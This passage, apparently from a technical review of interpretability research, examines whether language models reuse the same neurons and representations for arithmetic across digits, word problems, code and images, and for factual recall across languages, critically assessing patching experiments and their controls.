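which is 1 when the model answers correctly. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has 20. The model gives the wrong answer, but the ratio is 0.95. If the ratio with everything ablated is 0.5, faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.9. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model still gets the sums right.

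Both tests also left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so any work those parts do to extract two numbers and an operation from a story was unaffected. The shared neurons are therefore necessary and nearly sufficient only for the last part of the process, and two formats could differ completely in the earlier steps.

### Repairing wrong answers

One experiment tested problems that a model solves in one format but not in another. Suppose Llama-3-8B answers 66 to a story about adding 44 and 22 cookies but completes "44 + 22 =" with 64. Naganna and colleagues ran the model on the story, saved the activations of the shared neurons at the last position, and copied them into the run on "44 + 22 =", changing nothing else. They counted a repair if the answer changed to 66.

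Copying the activations of about 50 selected neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, whether the activations came from code or from word problems. It repaired 80% to 85% of the failures in multiplication. For division, activations from word problems repaired about 90%, but activations from code gave more variable results, which got worse with larger sets of neurons. The researchers suspect that the larger sets included neurons with code-specific activity that interfered with the answer. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

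Naganna and colleagues infer that most failures arise because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit. But the patch may just copy over the answer. It covers layers 16 to 31, and the probes could decode the answer from layer 19 onward, so the answer was available in 13 of the 16 patched layers. If the copied activations encode "66", the remaining layers only have to output it. The patch would then fix the error even if the digit run had reached 64 by an entirely different method.

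The types of neuron involved make this more plausible. When the researchers labelled the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B by heuristic, 75% to 81% of the labels in each format described the result, such as its range or last digits, while a minority described the numbers being added. Copying a few hundred neurons that each favour results compatible with 66 is close to copying the answer.

The method includes a relevant control, which takes the activations from a problem with different numbers. In discussing the results, Naganna and colleagues compare matching problems only with random neurons and do not mention how this mismatched control turned out. Even a clear result would leave part of the question open. If activations from a story whose answer is 80 were copied into the failed run on "44 + 22 =" and the model answered 66, the patch would have switched on some general arithmetic ability.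 If the model did not answer 66, the repair must depend on information specific to the problem, but that information could be the answer itself, copied over from the story.

Two changes would make the experiment more informative. One is to use a story with different numbers but the same result, such as 50 and 16. If it repaired "44 + 22 =" just as often, the specific numbers being added would be irrelevant and the patch would be carrying the result. The other is to patch only layers 16 to 18, before the answer is easy to decode, and let the later layers finish the calculation.

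A transplanted answer would still show that the formats encode results similarly at this depth, since later layers in a digit run can use activations from a story or a program. However, all three formats end in the same digit tokens, so one would expect a common encoding of the result just before the output, whether or not the calculation is shared.

### Do the shared neurons follow the same rules?

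Naganna and colleagues also checked whether each shared neuron had the same heuristic types in all three formats. A neuron can have several types, so they divided the number it had in all three formats by the number it had in at least one. This ratio averaged 0.64 in Llama-3-8B. The types matched exactly for 30.6% of the neurons on average, and for 53.9% of the addition neurons. When they shuffled the labels among the addition neurons, about 5% matched exactly, so the agreement is far above chance.

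One reason to read these figures cautiously is that the neuron types are broad. A neuron would count as "result modulo" in both digits and code even if it favoured results divisible by 8 in digits and results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 in code.

The labelling method also guarantees some of the agreement. A neuron's result label is based on how much it contributes to the answer's logit, which is its activation multiplied by the effect of its output vector. The output vector is part of the model's weights, so it raises the logits of the same answers in every format. Even a neuron with the same activation on every prompt would therefore get the same result label each time. Shuffling labels between neurons can't correct for this. The labels for the numbers being added come from the activations alone, so agreement on those would be more convincing, but the averages combine both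 kinds of label.

### When the sum is not the answer

A question about months avoids some of these problems, because the model has to compute a sum that it never outputs. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. This is surprising because the model represents the months in a circle and could move six steps around it. Instead it uses waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-10 addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark had also found these waves in sums. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, take part in all the tasks studied, with separate groups for the different periods.

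Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, also describes a test of the sum's effect in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, its account of the same work. When the model was asked "What month is sixteen months after August?", shifting the representation of the sum along its circles changed the month that the model gave. Later layers still had to convert the sum into a month, so the edit could not have inserted the month's name directly, as copied neurons can insert "66".

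In a footnote to the same account, the researchers acknowledge that they amplified the circles to many times their natural size, and they call the evidence compelling but incomplete. An edit that large might affect the output in ways that the model's normal activity does not. The neurons' activation patterns are therefore important additional evidence. Goodfire plotted individual neurons on four tasks and found strikingly similar patterns, which is a closer comparison than matching broad types of heuristic.

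So at least some neurons that add digits also add quantities expressed as words, and they do more than produce digit tokens. This makes Naganna and colleagues' wider conclusion more credible than their repair experiment alone does, although tests with months and days differ from tests with stories and code.

### Choosing the operation first

In a word problem, unlike in "5 + 3 =", the model has to work out from the story whether to add or subtract. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated this step from the calculation in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (CoT, or chain of thought, means writing out intermediate steps before answering.) For a question about someone who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, they asked either for the answer, 10, or only for the expression, 12 × (50/60). They also asked some questions with letters in place of numbers.

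Without intermediate steps, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at writing the expression for a word problem than at calculating its value. Allowing intermediate steps raised average accuracy across four models by 58.7 percentage points on the calculation but by only 6.7 points on expressions with letters. The two skills are therefore at least partly separable in the models' behavior.

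To find out whether they are also separate inside the model, Cheng and colleagues generated 3,600 simple word problems and traced the state at the last position. In Llama-3 8B, information about the operation reaches that position in layers 13 and 14, where the logits for "+", "add" and similar tokens begin to differ between addition and subtraction problems. The numbers arrive in layers 15 and 16, and the MLP in layer 18 has the largest effect on the result.

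They then copied the last position's state from one story into another, one layer at a time. The first story called for 5 + 3 and the second for 11 − 7. The outcome depended on which layer they copied:

| Layer copied | What the copied state contains | Answer that becomes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 14 | Addition, mostly without the numbers | 18, from 11 + 7 |
| 15 to 16 | Addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | 8, while 18 becomes less probable |
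| 18 | The calculation | 8, from 5 + 3 |

The 18 in the first row cannot be a transplanted answer, because neither story had 18 as its answer. The model must have combined the operation from one story with the numbers from the other. At layer 14 the last position encodes the operation, addition, and over the next two layers it collects the numbers from its own prompt. Copying layer 18 for the same pair of stories instead produces the first story's answer. Any late patch, such as the one Naganna and colleagues used, risks copying an answer in this way.

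The operation also transferred from stories that contained no numbers. Cheng and colleagues copied the model's state from a story whose answer was x − y into a story that called for 5 + 3. The probability of 2, the answer to 5 − 3, began to rise at layer 13 and overtook that of 8 at layer 15. The effect was nearly the same when the two stories had unrelated wording, and the transfer also worked for multiplication and division. The model therefore represents the operation in a way that is common to many stories, and later layers use this representation.

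It is less clear how far this representation extends beyond stories. The experiment used only English problems and exchanged states between word problems with numbers and word problems with letters. It did not test whether a story about giving cookies away and the expression "5 − 3" produce the same representation of subtraction.

### Getting the numbers to the last position

The route that the numbers take does seem to depend on the format. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the smallest amount of communication between positions that would still let a model do sums. For two-number addition in Llama-3-8B, their method replaces the state at each position after the first 15 layers with an average. For the first number in "44 + 22 =", this is

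average of h("44") over the prompts "44 + b =", for many values of b

where h is the state at "44". The same goes for "22", with the first number varying, and the state at "=" is an average over all pairs of numbers. Each number's position keeps its own number, and every position keeps whatever follows from the prompt being an addition problem, but no position has specific information about a number elsewhere in the prompt.

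After that, only the last position may collect information from the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. From layer 17 onwards, it has to finish the calculation on its own. Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of problems that this stripped-down model solves out of those that the full model solves. They developed the method on sums of three numbers, where it reached 0.995, and then tried other ways of posing a two-number problem:

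| Prompt | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Bare expression in digits | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| "The sum of 44 and 22 is" (or "difference") | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "What is the sum of 44 and 22? Answer:" (or "difference") | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "If you add 44 to 22, you will get" (or "subtract") | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Story about John's and Jane's cookies | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python program that prints the result | 0.001 | 0.020 |

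The full model solved at least 99% of the stories and programs, so the failures come from the restrictions. English words alone don't cause them, because "The sum of 44 and 22 is" still works perfectly. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to handle the meaning of stories and code.

The experimental setup suggests a more specific explanation. If the averages were computed separately for each prompt template, as they seem to have been, they would preserve general information about the story at the last position, including that it calls for addition, but erase any number that had moved away from its own token. In "John has 44 cookies", an early attention head might copy 44 to "cookies", where the last position might normally collect it. In a program that sets a to 44 and later prints a + b, an early layer might copy 44 to the second "a". Restoring only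 the early attention from those positions to the numbers would test this.

The timing that Cheng and colleagues found fits this explanation. In their stories, too, the numbers reached the last position in layers 15 and 16, the two layers in which Mamidanna and colleagues allowed them to. Stories and digits could therefore share this last stage and differ in the earlier ones. One complication is that Cheng and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests.

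Few components seem to be involved in that last stage. For A + B + C, Mamidanna and colleagues could remove 59 of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 and still get 95.5% accuracy. Three of the five remaining heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that a few heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position. Similarly restricted versions of Pythia and GPT-J kept only 62% and 65% of correct additions. The method requires each number to be a single token, which excludes models such as Qwen and Gemma that split numbers into digits.

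### Does the calculation take its input from the hub?

Llama-3 most plausibly handles each format differently in its early and middle layers, then calculates in largely the same way in later layers. In a word problem, early attention probably links numbers to people and things, and the middle layers identify the operation. Much of that work is unnecessary for a bare expression. By about layer 18, many of the same neurons seem to receive similar information from both formats.

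If this picture is right, arithmetic is only partly format-specific, but the calculation may still not depend on the semantic hub. A calculation needs an operation and two numbers, and the evidence about the operation differs from the evidence about the numbers.

Word problems probably do use a shared representation of the operation. It lies in the middle of the model, is similar for stories with different wording, and changing it changes the calculation that the model performs on the numbers in the prompt. This is much better evidence than steering a finished answer in a late layer. With a bare expression, the model may get the operation more directly, because Nikankin and colleagues found a head in layer 2 that copies the operator to the "=" position. To test whether stories and expressions share a usable representation of subtraction, one could copy the layer-14 state from a subtraction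 story to the "=" in "5 + 3 =" and see whether the answer moves towards 2.

It is harder to tell whether the numbers pass through the shared semantic hub. The same neurons add 6 and 8 whether the 8 is written as a digit or given as August, so by layer 18 the model must represent August in much the same way as the number 8. This is evidence against a calculation that accepts only digit tokens as input. But the model might associate August with 8 in its first few layers, before the middle layers where the hub is supposed to be.

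The averaging experiment doesn't show whether the heads copy a format-neutral representation of 44 or only what the model derived from the token itself. So the numbers in a digit sum may still bypass shared semantic representations, even if the neurons that add them are also used for stories, code and calendars.

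## What changes when the same question comes as an image?

A picture of "56 + 14" contains no digit tokens, so a model has to get the numbers from the pixels. In most vision-language models, a separately trained image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors. An adapter, often a small neural network, then maps these vectors into the language model's embedding space. The language model processes them like text tokens, in the same residual stream.

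Wu and colleagues found signs that images reach the semantic hub too. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model uses the same components for an image as for the equivalent text.

The researchers wrote a text version and an image version of five tasks: counting objects of one kind, doing arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object given its position in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. For arithmetic, the image showed the calculation in large black print on white. The circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP neurons, and for each task and format the researchers kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

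| Model | Correct on text sums | Correct on image sums | Size of text circuit | Size of image circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.2% | 67.6% | 1% | 3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 25.7% | 22.7% | 6% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0% | 87.5% | 2% | 5% |

Pixtral's circuits are a poor guide to successful arithmetic because it gets most of the calculations wrong in both formats. All three models write numbers digit by digit. The researchers scored components only by their effect on the first digit, so the circuit they found for 56 + 14 is a circuit for producing the "7" in "70".

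### Different components, interchangeable roles

Nikankin and colleagues divided every prompt into three parts. The data positions hold the calculation, as text or image patches. The query positions hold the question about it, which is the same text in both versions. The answer position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. A neuron can matter at one position but not another, so they compared the circuits part by part.

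They also corrected the overlap for chance, using random circuits of the same sizes:

corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

On average, the text and image circuits shared 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position.

Differences in circuit size may explain part of this. If a small circuit lies entirely inside one twice as large, their overlap is only 0.5, but the correction treats the maximum as 1. On average, image circuits contained 15% of all components and text circuits contained 7%. Much of that difference is probably at the data positions, though, since an image takes up many more positions than a short text. Li and Subramani also found that neuron circuits are unstable, which could lower the overlap too.

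The swap test is more informative. To test the query part, the researchers took the text circuit, replaced its query components with those of the image circuit, and measured

faithfulness( text data part + image query part + text answer part ) on text prompts

Nikankin and colleagues did the reverse on image prompts and averaged the two results. Exchanging the query parts or the answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but exchanging the data parts reduced it to the level of randomly chosen components. They conclude that the models handle the question and produce the answer in functionally equivalent ways for both formats, but process the data differently.

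So two circuits can share only 12% of their components at the query positions and still work in place of each other. This is the clearest evidence so far that low overlap doesn't imply a different procedure. The researchers suggest that the models contain redundant components with similar functions. Another possibility is that the few shared components account for most of each circuit's performance. Keeping only those components would distinguish between these explanations, because faithfulness would stay high if they account for most of the performance and fall sharply if the circuits rely on redundant components instead.

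The swap test, like other cross-format faithfulness tests, transfers only a list of components, not their activations. It therefore doesn't show that a component carries the same signal for a pictured 56 as for a typed one.

### Putting late image states into early layers

Nikankin and colleagues next asked why images give worse results than text if most of the later processing is equivalent. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer, then averaged these similarities over the image. The average rose slowly with depth, and by the time it was high, the later positions had already received most of the information they use from the data. On this account, the model forms a representation shared by text and images, but too late to use it fully.

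Back-patching tests this idea. For arithmetic in Gemma-3-12B, the best version worked as follows. The model processed the image prompt once, and the researchers saved the states of all image tokens at layer 32. They then ran the same prompt again and, at layer 5, made the replacement

h₅(image tokens) ← h₃₂(image tokens)

The remaining layers ran normally, so from layer 5 onwards they could use the late, more text-like states. For arithmetic, the best transfer was from around layer 11 to layer 7 in Qwen2-VL and from around layer 37 to layer 10 in Pixtral.

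Back-patching raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points across all models and tasks, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. That average implies a gain of roughly 8 points for arithmetic, compared with 3 points or less for counting, colours and facts. Back-patching also raised accuracy on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma.

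These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one, apparently using the same questions to choose it and to measure its gain. A more serious concern is that back-patching sends the image states through many of the layers twice, and this extra computation might help even if their resemblance to text didn't matter.

Nikankin and colleagues back-patched text prompts as a control, since text has no alignment to gain. This helped less than back-patching images in about 79% of cases. But Qwen2-VL and Gemma already solve 99% of the text sums, so extra computation could hardly have raised their accuracy. Text accuracy for sentiment was also at least 97% in all three models. Factual recall leaves more room for improvement, and there the control did better than image back-patching for most layer combinations in Qwen2-VL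 and Gemma. A fairer control would use text problems hard enough that accuracy on them is as low as it is on images.

Repeating the procedure worsened results in all but one combination of model and task. This counts against the simplest version of the extra-computation explanation, although the researchers suspect that repeated patching pushes the states too far from what the later layers normally receive.

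### Is the alignment really late?

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about at which layers image and text representations align. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found evidence for late alignment in LLaVA models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model. They trained probes to identify what a picture shows from the model's states at the question tokens. The probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late layers.

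Their patching results give less support to back-patching as a remedy. On factual questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its original language model got right, back-patching recovered 13% of the lost accuracy. Inserting early MLP outputs from the language model at selected positions recovered 35%, but inserting them at random positions also recovered 16%.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, dispute that text and image representations generally align only in later layers. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer of Gemma 3 4B and generated an image whose representation at that layer pointed in the same direction. If another model recognised Jupiter in the image, the two representations must have shared something meaningful. At layer 1, this worked for more than half of the animals and activities and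 70% of the seasons, although they gave the recognising model the category as a hint. The method can demonstrate alignment but not its absence, so these figures are lower bounds. The concepts tested didn't include numbers.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the usual comparison, between image and text tokens at the same layer, might miss early alignment. Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with text tokens from every layer. In one combination of models, image tokens at the input mostly resembled text states from layer 8, and in another, image tokens at every layer resembled text from layer 16. The image encoder has already done a lot of processing, so image tokens can enter the language model in a form that text reaches only in later layers. The rising similarity that Nikankin and colleagues measured could then partly reflect the text reaching that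 form. In an example with printed words, the text states closest to the image tokens corresponded exactly to the words in the picture, which is encouraging for pictured sums. However, Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether these similarities affect the model's answers.

If image tokens changed little inside the language model, it would be harder to explain why their late states help. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), a small study of PaliGemma-3B, replaced states in the last three layers with states from layers 2 to 4. Replacing the states of image tokens barely changed the output distribution (a divergence of 0.20), while replacing those of text tokens changed it drastically (34.23). The comparison is uneven because the text tokens included the last position, from which the model directly produces its answer, so overwriting it that late was bound to ruin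 the output. The effect for image tokens may be small partly because information from them had already reached other positions.

Placing the question before the image can change how the model represents the image, and these changes can affect its answer. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, used this order in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which allows image tokens to take in information from the question. The image tokens' states in the middle-to-late layers then marked which objects were relevant. Adding this mark to another object changed the answer, for example from one green shape to two. Nikankin and colleagues put the image before the question, so their image tokens couldn't adapt to the task.

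The late-alignment explanation is therefore plausible for some models but not established in general. Back-patching shows that something in the late states is useful in earlier layers, but not that it is their resemblance to text.

### Reading, reasoning and representation

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that models often write much shorter answers to text in an image and skip the intermediate steps. This may explain part of the gap between formats without involving a semantic hub. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of grade-school word problems as text and 30.7% as images. When it transcribed the image and then solved the transcript in a separate run, it reached 94.8%, so it could evidently read the problems. Training models on their own text-mode solutions, paired with images of the same problems, closed the gap.

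This can't explain the gap on the sums that Nikankin and colleagues used, because their prompts asked for a single number in both formats. That gap could come from models misreading the images. Sun and colleagues found that the font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting caused the largest losses.

Newer models still do worse with images, but the drop is smaller when the images show text. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things they name, and accuracy fell in all 42 models, by 19.6 points on average. The loss was much smaller when the pictures showed the printed words instead.

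Reading such pictures does seem to require special processing at the image positions. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off all the experts at the image positions of Qwen3-VL lowered its overall score by only 2.0 points, but lowered its score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, by 17. Gemma 4 lost 25.5 points overall and 55 on TextVQA. Reading text was the only ability that needed these experts in every model tested. This fits the swap test, in which the data parts were the ones that differed between formats.

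### Models trained on images from the start

Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 models on facts about things in pictures, leaving out every picture that a model failed to identify. Four LLaVA models lost between 36% and 44% of their original language model's accuracy. Five models trained on images from the start lost between 0% and about 5% when given a picture instead of a name. For models with an added image encoder, the text score came from the language model before image training, so some of their loss could have come from forgetting facts during that training.

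A model may not need to train on images from the start. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also began as a text-only model, but its developers then trained it on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data, and it lost only 6.7%. In both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which did learn from images from the start, pictures and names engaged the same two groups of layers and positions. The LLaVA models used only the later group for pictures.

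Early image training doesn't produce identical circuits, however. Gemma-3-12B is also one of the three models in which Nikankin and colleagues found largely separate components, and its accuracy on sums was still 11.5 points lower with images than with text. The two findings are compatible because Venhoff and colleagues compared whole attention and MLP blocks, not single neurons. Part of Gemma's remaining gap probably comes from misidentifying pictures. On factual recall, it scored 80.7% with text and 66.5% with images when the researchers counted every picture, but it had no gap in the study that excluded misidentified ones.

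### The same number in rotated directions

A newer experiment shows how different neurons could do equivalent arithmetic. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions as text or as images, such as 17 + 35 in text and 91 − 39 in an image, both of which equal 52. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they searched the state at the last position in layer 43 of 48 for 22 directions that control the answer. When they replaced only the part of the state along those directions with the same part of the state from another problem, the model gave the other problem's complete answer 69% to 86% of the time.

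The model does not seem to represent numbers the same way in text and images, because directions learned from one work less well in the other. For the same operation, they had only 53.2% of the effect of directions learned in the target format, where 0% is the effect of random directions. Within one format, directions transferred between addition and subtraction had 77.3% on the same scale. At this point in the model, format therefore affects the directions more than the operation does. Kisako and colleagues' comparison of circuits for digits and number words had the opposite emphasis.

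The researchers then looked for a simple conversion between formats. Suppose the answer changes from 52 to 71, and let Δ be the resulting change along the 22 directions. They fitted

Δ(image) ≈ α Q Δ(text)

where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and α is a single scaling factor. With this conversion, transfer rose to 91.4% on problems not used for the fit. A random rotation failed. So text and images arrange the numbers in nearly the same pattern, but the pattern points in partly different directions and is about a third smaller for images.

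The pattern does more than prepare the next digit. Thirteen of the 22 directions have almost no effect on the digit the model is about to write. For pairs of numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, replacing one number's values along these directions with the other's left the first digit unchanged but changed the second to match in 77.6% of cases. The model has therefore computed the whole number before it starts writing. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, gave the same overall results.

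Since each neuron responds to fixed directions, a 52 from text and a 52 from an image will tend to activate different neurons, even if those neurons go on to do the same thing. This could explain why text and image circuits overlap so little at the answer position yet can replace each other. Nobody has tested the connection directly, though, and the two studies used different generations of Gemma.

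It also complicates the idea of a shared representation. Similarity measures that ignore rotation would treat the two patterns as nearly identical, but a component that reads one can't necessarily use the other. Layer 43 probably comes after most of the calculation, so the experiment concerns the sum rather than the numbers being added. Repeating the experiment on the 17 and the 35 in the middle layers would test whether pictured and typed numbers already have a common form when the model adds them.

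## Do factual lookups go through a language-neutral representation?

A model has to recall a fact from its weights, whereas it can work out a sum from the numbers in the prompt. For example, the prompt "The main religion in Thailand is" doesn't contain the answer, "Buddhism". The Spanish version is "La religión principal de Tailandia es el", and its answer is "budismo". The two prompts share hardly any tokens, so a model that answers both correctly either learned the fact separately in each language or can retrieve one stored fact from both prompts.

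Researchers usually divide a fact such as "Thailand's main religion is Buddhism" into a subject (Thailand), a relation (main religion) and an attribute (Buddhism). The model could handle each part in a language-neutral or language-specific way.

### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-J and a 48-layer version of GPT-2, each on about 1,200 English prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They describe three steps.

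The early MLP blocks enrich the subject by adding related information to the state at its last token. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that state and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, the rate was 4.1%. Removing the output of the early MLP blocks lowered the rate by about 88%, while removing the output of the attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%.

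The relation then reaches the last position. The researchers traced this by stopping the last position from attending to certain tokens over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject tokens reduced it by up to 60%, but this effect occurred in later layers, so the last position receives the relation before it receives information from the subject.

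Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the answer was the top token in at least one attention block's update to the last position. In the subject's own state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads don't simply copy whatever is most prominent there. When the researchers gave the heads a less enriched version of the subject from an early layer, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

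Some of the knowledge seems to be stored in the attention heads themselves. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events, a head's weights directly linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. A link from the token "Thailand" to "Buddhism" would not help with the Spanish "Tailandia" unless the model had already converted both names into something similar. The experiments used only English prompts, so they did not test whether this conversion happens.

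### Combining an English request with a Spanish subject

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested the steps across languages that included Spanish, Turkish, Russian, Korean and Arabic. They used the multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM, which have the usual transformer design, and mT5, which reads the prompt with one network and writes the answer with another. They took the state at the last token of an English prompt and copied it to the same position and layer in a second prompt. These examples illustrate the three kinds of pairs:

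| English prompt | Second prompt | Informative answer | What the copied state contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | The relation, but not yet the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" | Berlin, in its English spelling | The relation and the language, but not yet the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" | París, in its Spanish spelling | The relation, but not yet the language |

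All three answers were common at certain layers in XGLM and EuroLLM, so the last position in these models encodes the relation first, then the language of the answer, and then the answer itself. In mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same time, and the third answer was rare.

The second pair is the best evidence for a shared representation. Copying the English state erases whatever the last position contained about Germany, so the later layers have to get the subject from the Spanish tokens. The request for a capital comes from English. If the model can combine the two into "Berlin", it must represent "Alemania" in a form that works with an English request.

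The third pair is less conclusive because Paris also answers the English prompt. The copied state might already contain Paris, and the model might then write it in Spanish. The first pair makes this unlikely, since it shows that the relation arrives some layers before the answer. Copying the state from "France's capital is" into "El idioma oficial de Alemania es" would be a stricter test, because "Berlín" answers neither prompt.

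Fierro and colleagues conclude that the subject and relation are largely independent of language but extraction of the answer is not. In English, attention blocks did most of the extraction, as in GPT-2. In most other languages, MLP blocks often produced the answer when no earlier attention block had done so. However, they counted an extraction only if the top token was the answer in the language of the prompt. An attention block might extract a language-neutral or English form of "Buddhism", which an MLP block then converts to "budismo". Extraction could therefore be the same across languages, and only the later conversion would be language-specific.

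These results also cover only facts that the model recalled correctly, which for EuroLLM were 2,332 facts in English but 308 in Korean. Facts that the model can recall only in English don't appear in the comparison.

### Separating a concept from its language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tried to change the concept a model outputs without changing the output language, and to change the language without changing the concept. They prompted Llama-2 7B to translate single words, such as the German word for "book" into Italian in one prompt and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in another. They then copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

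Up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for lemon, and after that it gave "libro", the Italian word for book. Here the output language arrived before the concept, whereas in Fierro and colleagues' experiments it arrived after the relation. Fierro and colleagues think the last position first encodes the task it has to perform. The target language defines the task in a translation, while the relation defines it in a factual question.

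Dumas and colleagues then replaced the state at the French word for lemon, from a chosen layer onwards, with an average of the states for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part lᵢ. The average over k languages is then

(1/k) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σ lᵢ

which leaves the concept intact and blurs the languages together. If the model instead used a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages, the mixture should have confused it. In fact, the Chinese word for book became more probable than with a state from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same language had no such benefit. Six other models, including Llama-3 8B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, also did better with the average.

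The result could still arise from separate links for each language. An attention head applies a linear transformation to the states it copies, so if it linked each of the five words to the same Chinese word, each link would contribute a fifth of its normal effect to the average, and together they would produce the full effect. An experiment could rule this out by estimating the concept part from four languages and replacing only that part of the state in a fifth language.

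A second experiment makes a shared concept more plausible. Dumas and colleagues put the averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the word directly, or slightly better. The same states therefore support two quite different tasks. However, the experiments used only simple concepts, such as objects one could draw.

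### The opposite of small

Naming an antonym is also a kind of lookup, with "small" as the subject and "opposite" as the relation. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each. These activated a feature for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. Other features tracked the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text.

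In the comparison of English, French and Chinese in Claude 3.5 Haiku, 20 of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. The overlap is substantial, but the model doesn't use exactly the same features in each language.

The researchers then replaced one part of the circuit at a time:

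- When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- When they replaced the early features that track the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

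Because the replacement features came from English, their effect in French and Chinese is good causal evidence that both parts of the lookup are shared. But the synonym features had the intended effect only at about four times their normal activity, and the researchers used six times. So the features may capture only part of what the model uses.

Across many topics, translations of the same paragraph activated similar features in the middle layers and much less similar features in layers near the beginning and end. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did.

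### Where the answer gets lost

Models often give the right answer in one language and the wrong one in another, which is surprising if they can combine parts of a question across languages. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2 answers Toronto, although the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in its middle layers. Wang, Adel and colleagues argue in *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) that such failures mostly happen late, when the model converts an answer into the language of the question.

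One study tested Llama-2 7B and a small version of BLOOM on 2,619 facts. In Llama-2, the correct answer began to rise in both English and the target language around layer 12 of 32. At layer 28, the English form began to fall while the target-language form kept rising. When the model got a fact wrong, the correct answer still rose in the middle layers, but a wrong answer in the target language overtook it near the end.

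To repair these errors, Wang and colleagues replaced the last few layers with a linear function:

final state ≈ W × (state at layer 30) + b

They fitted one such function per language, using facts the model already recalled correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2, and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM with a function starting at layer 21. A function shared by all relations can't contain the missing facts, so the answers it recovered must already have been in the state. But the net gain was only about 16% of Llama-2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. Either the function fails to repair many conversion errors, or a large share of the errors have another cause.

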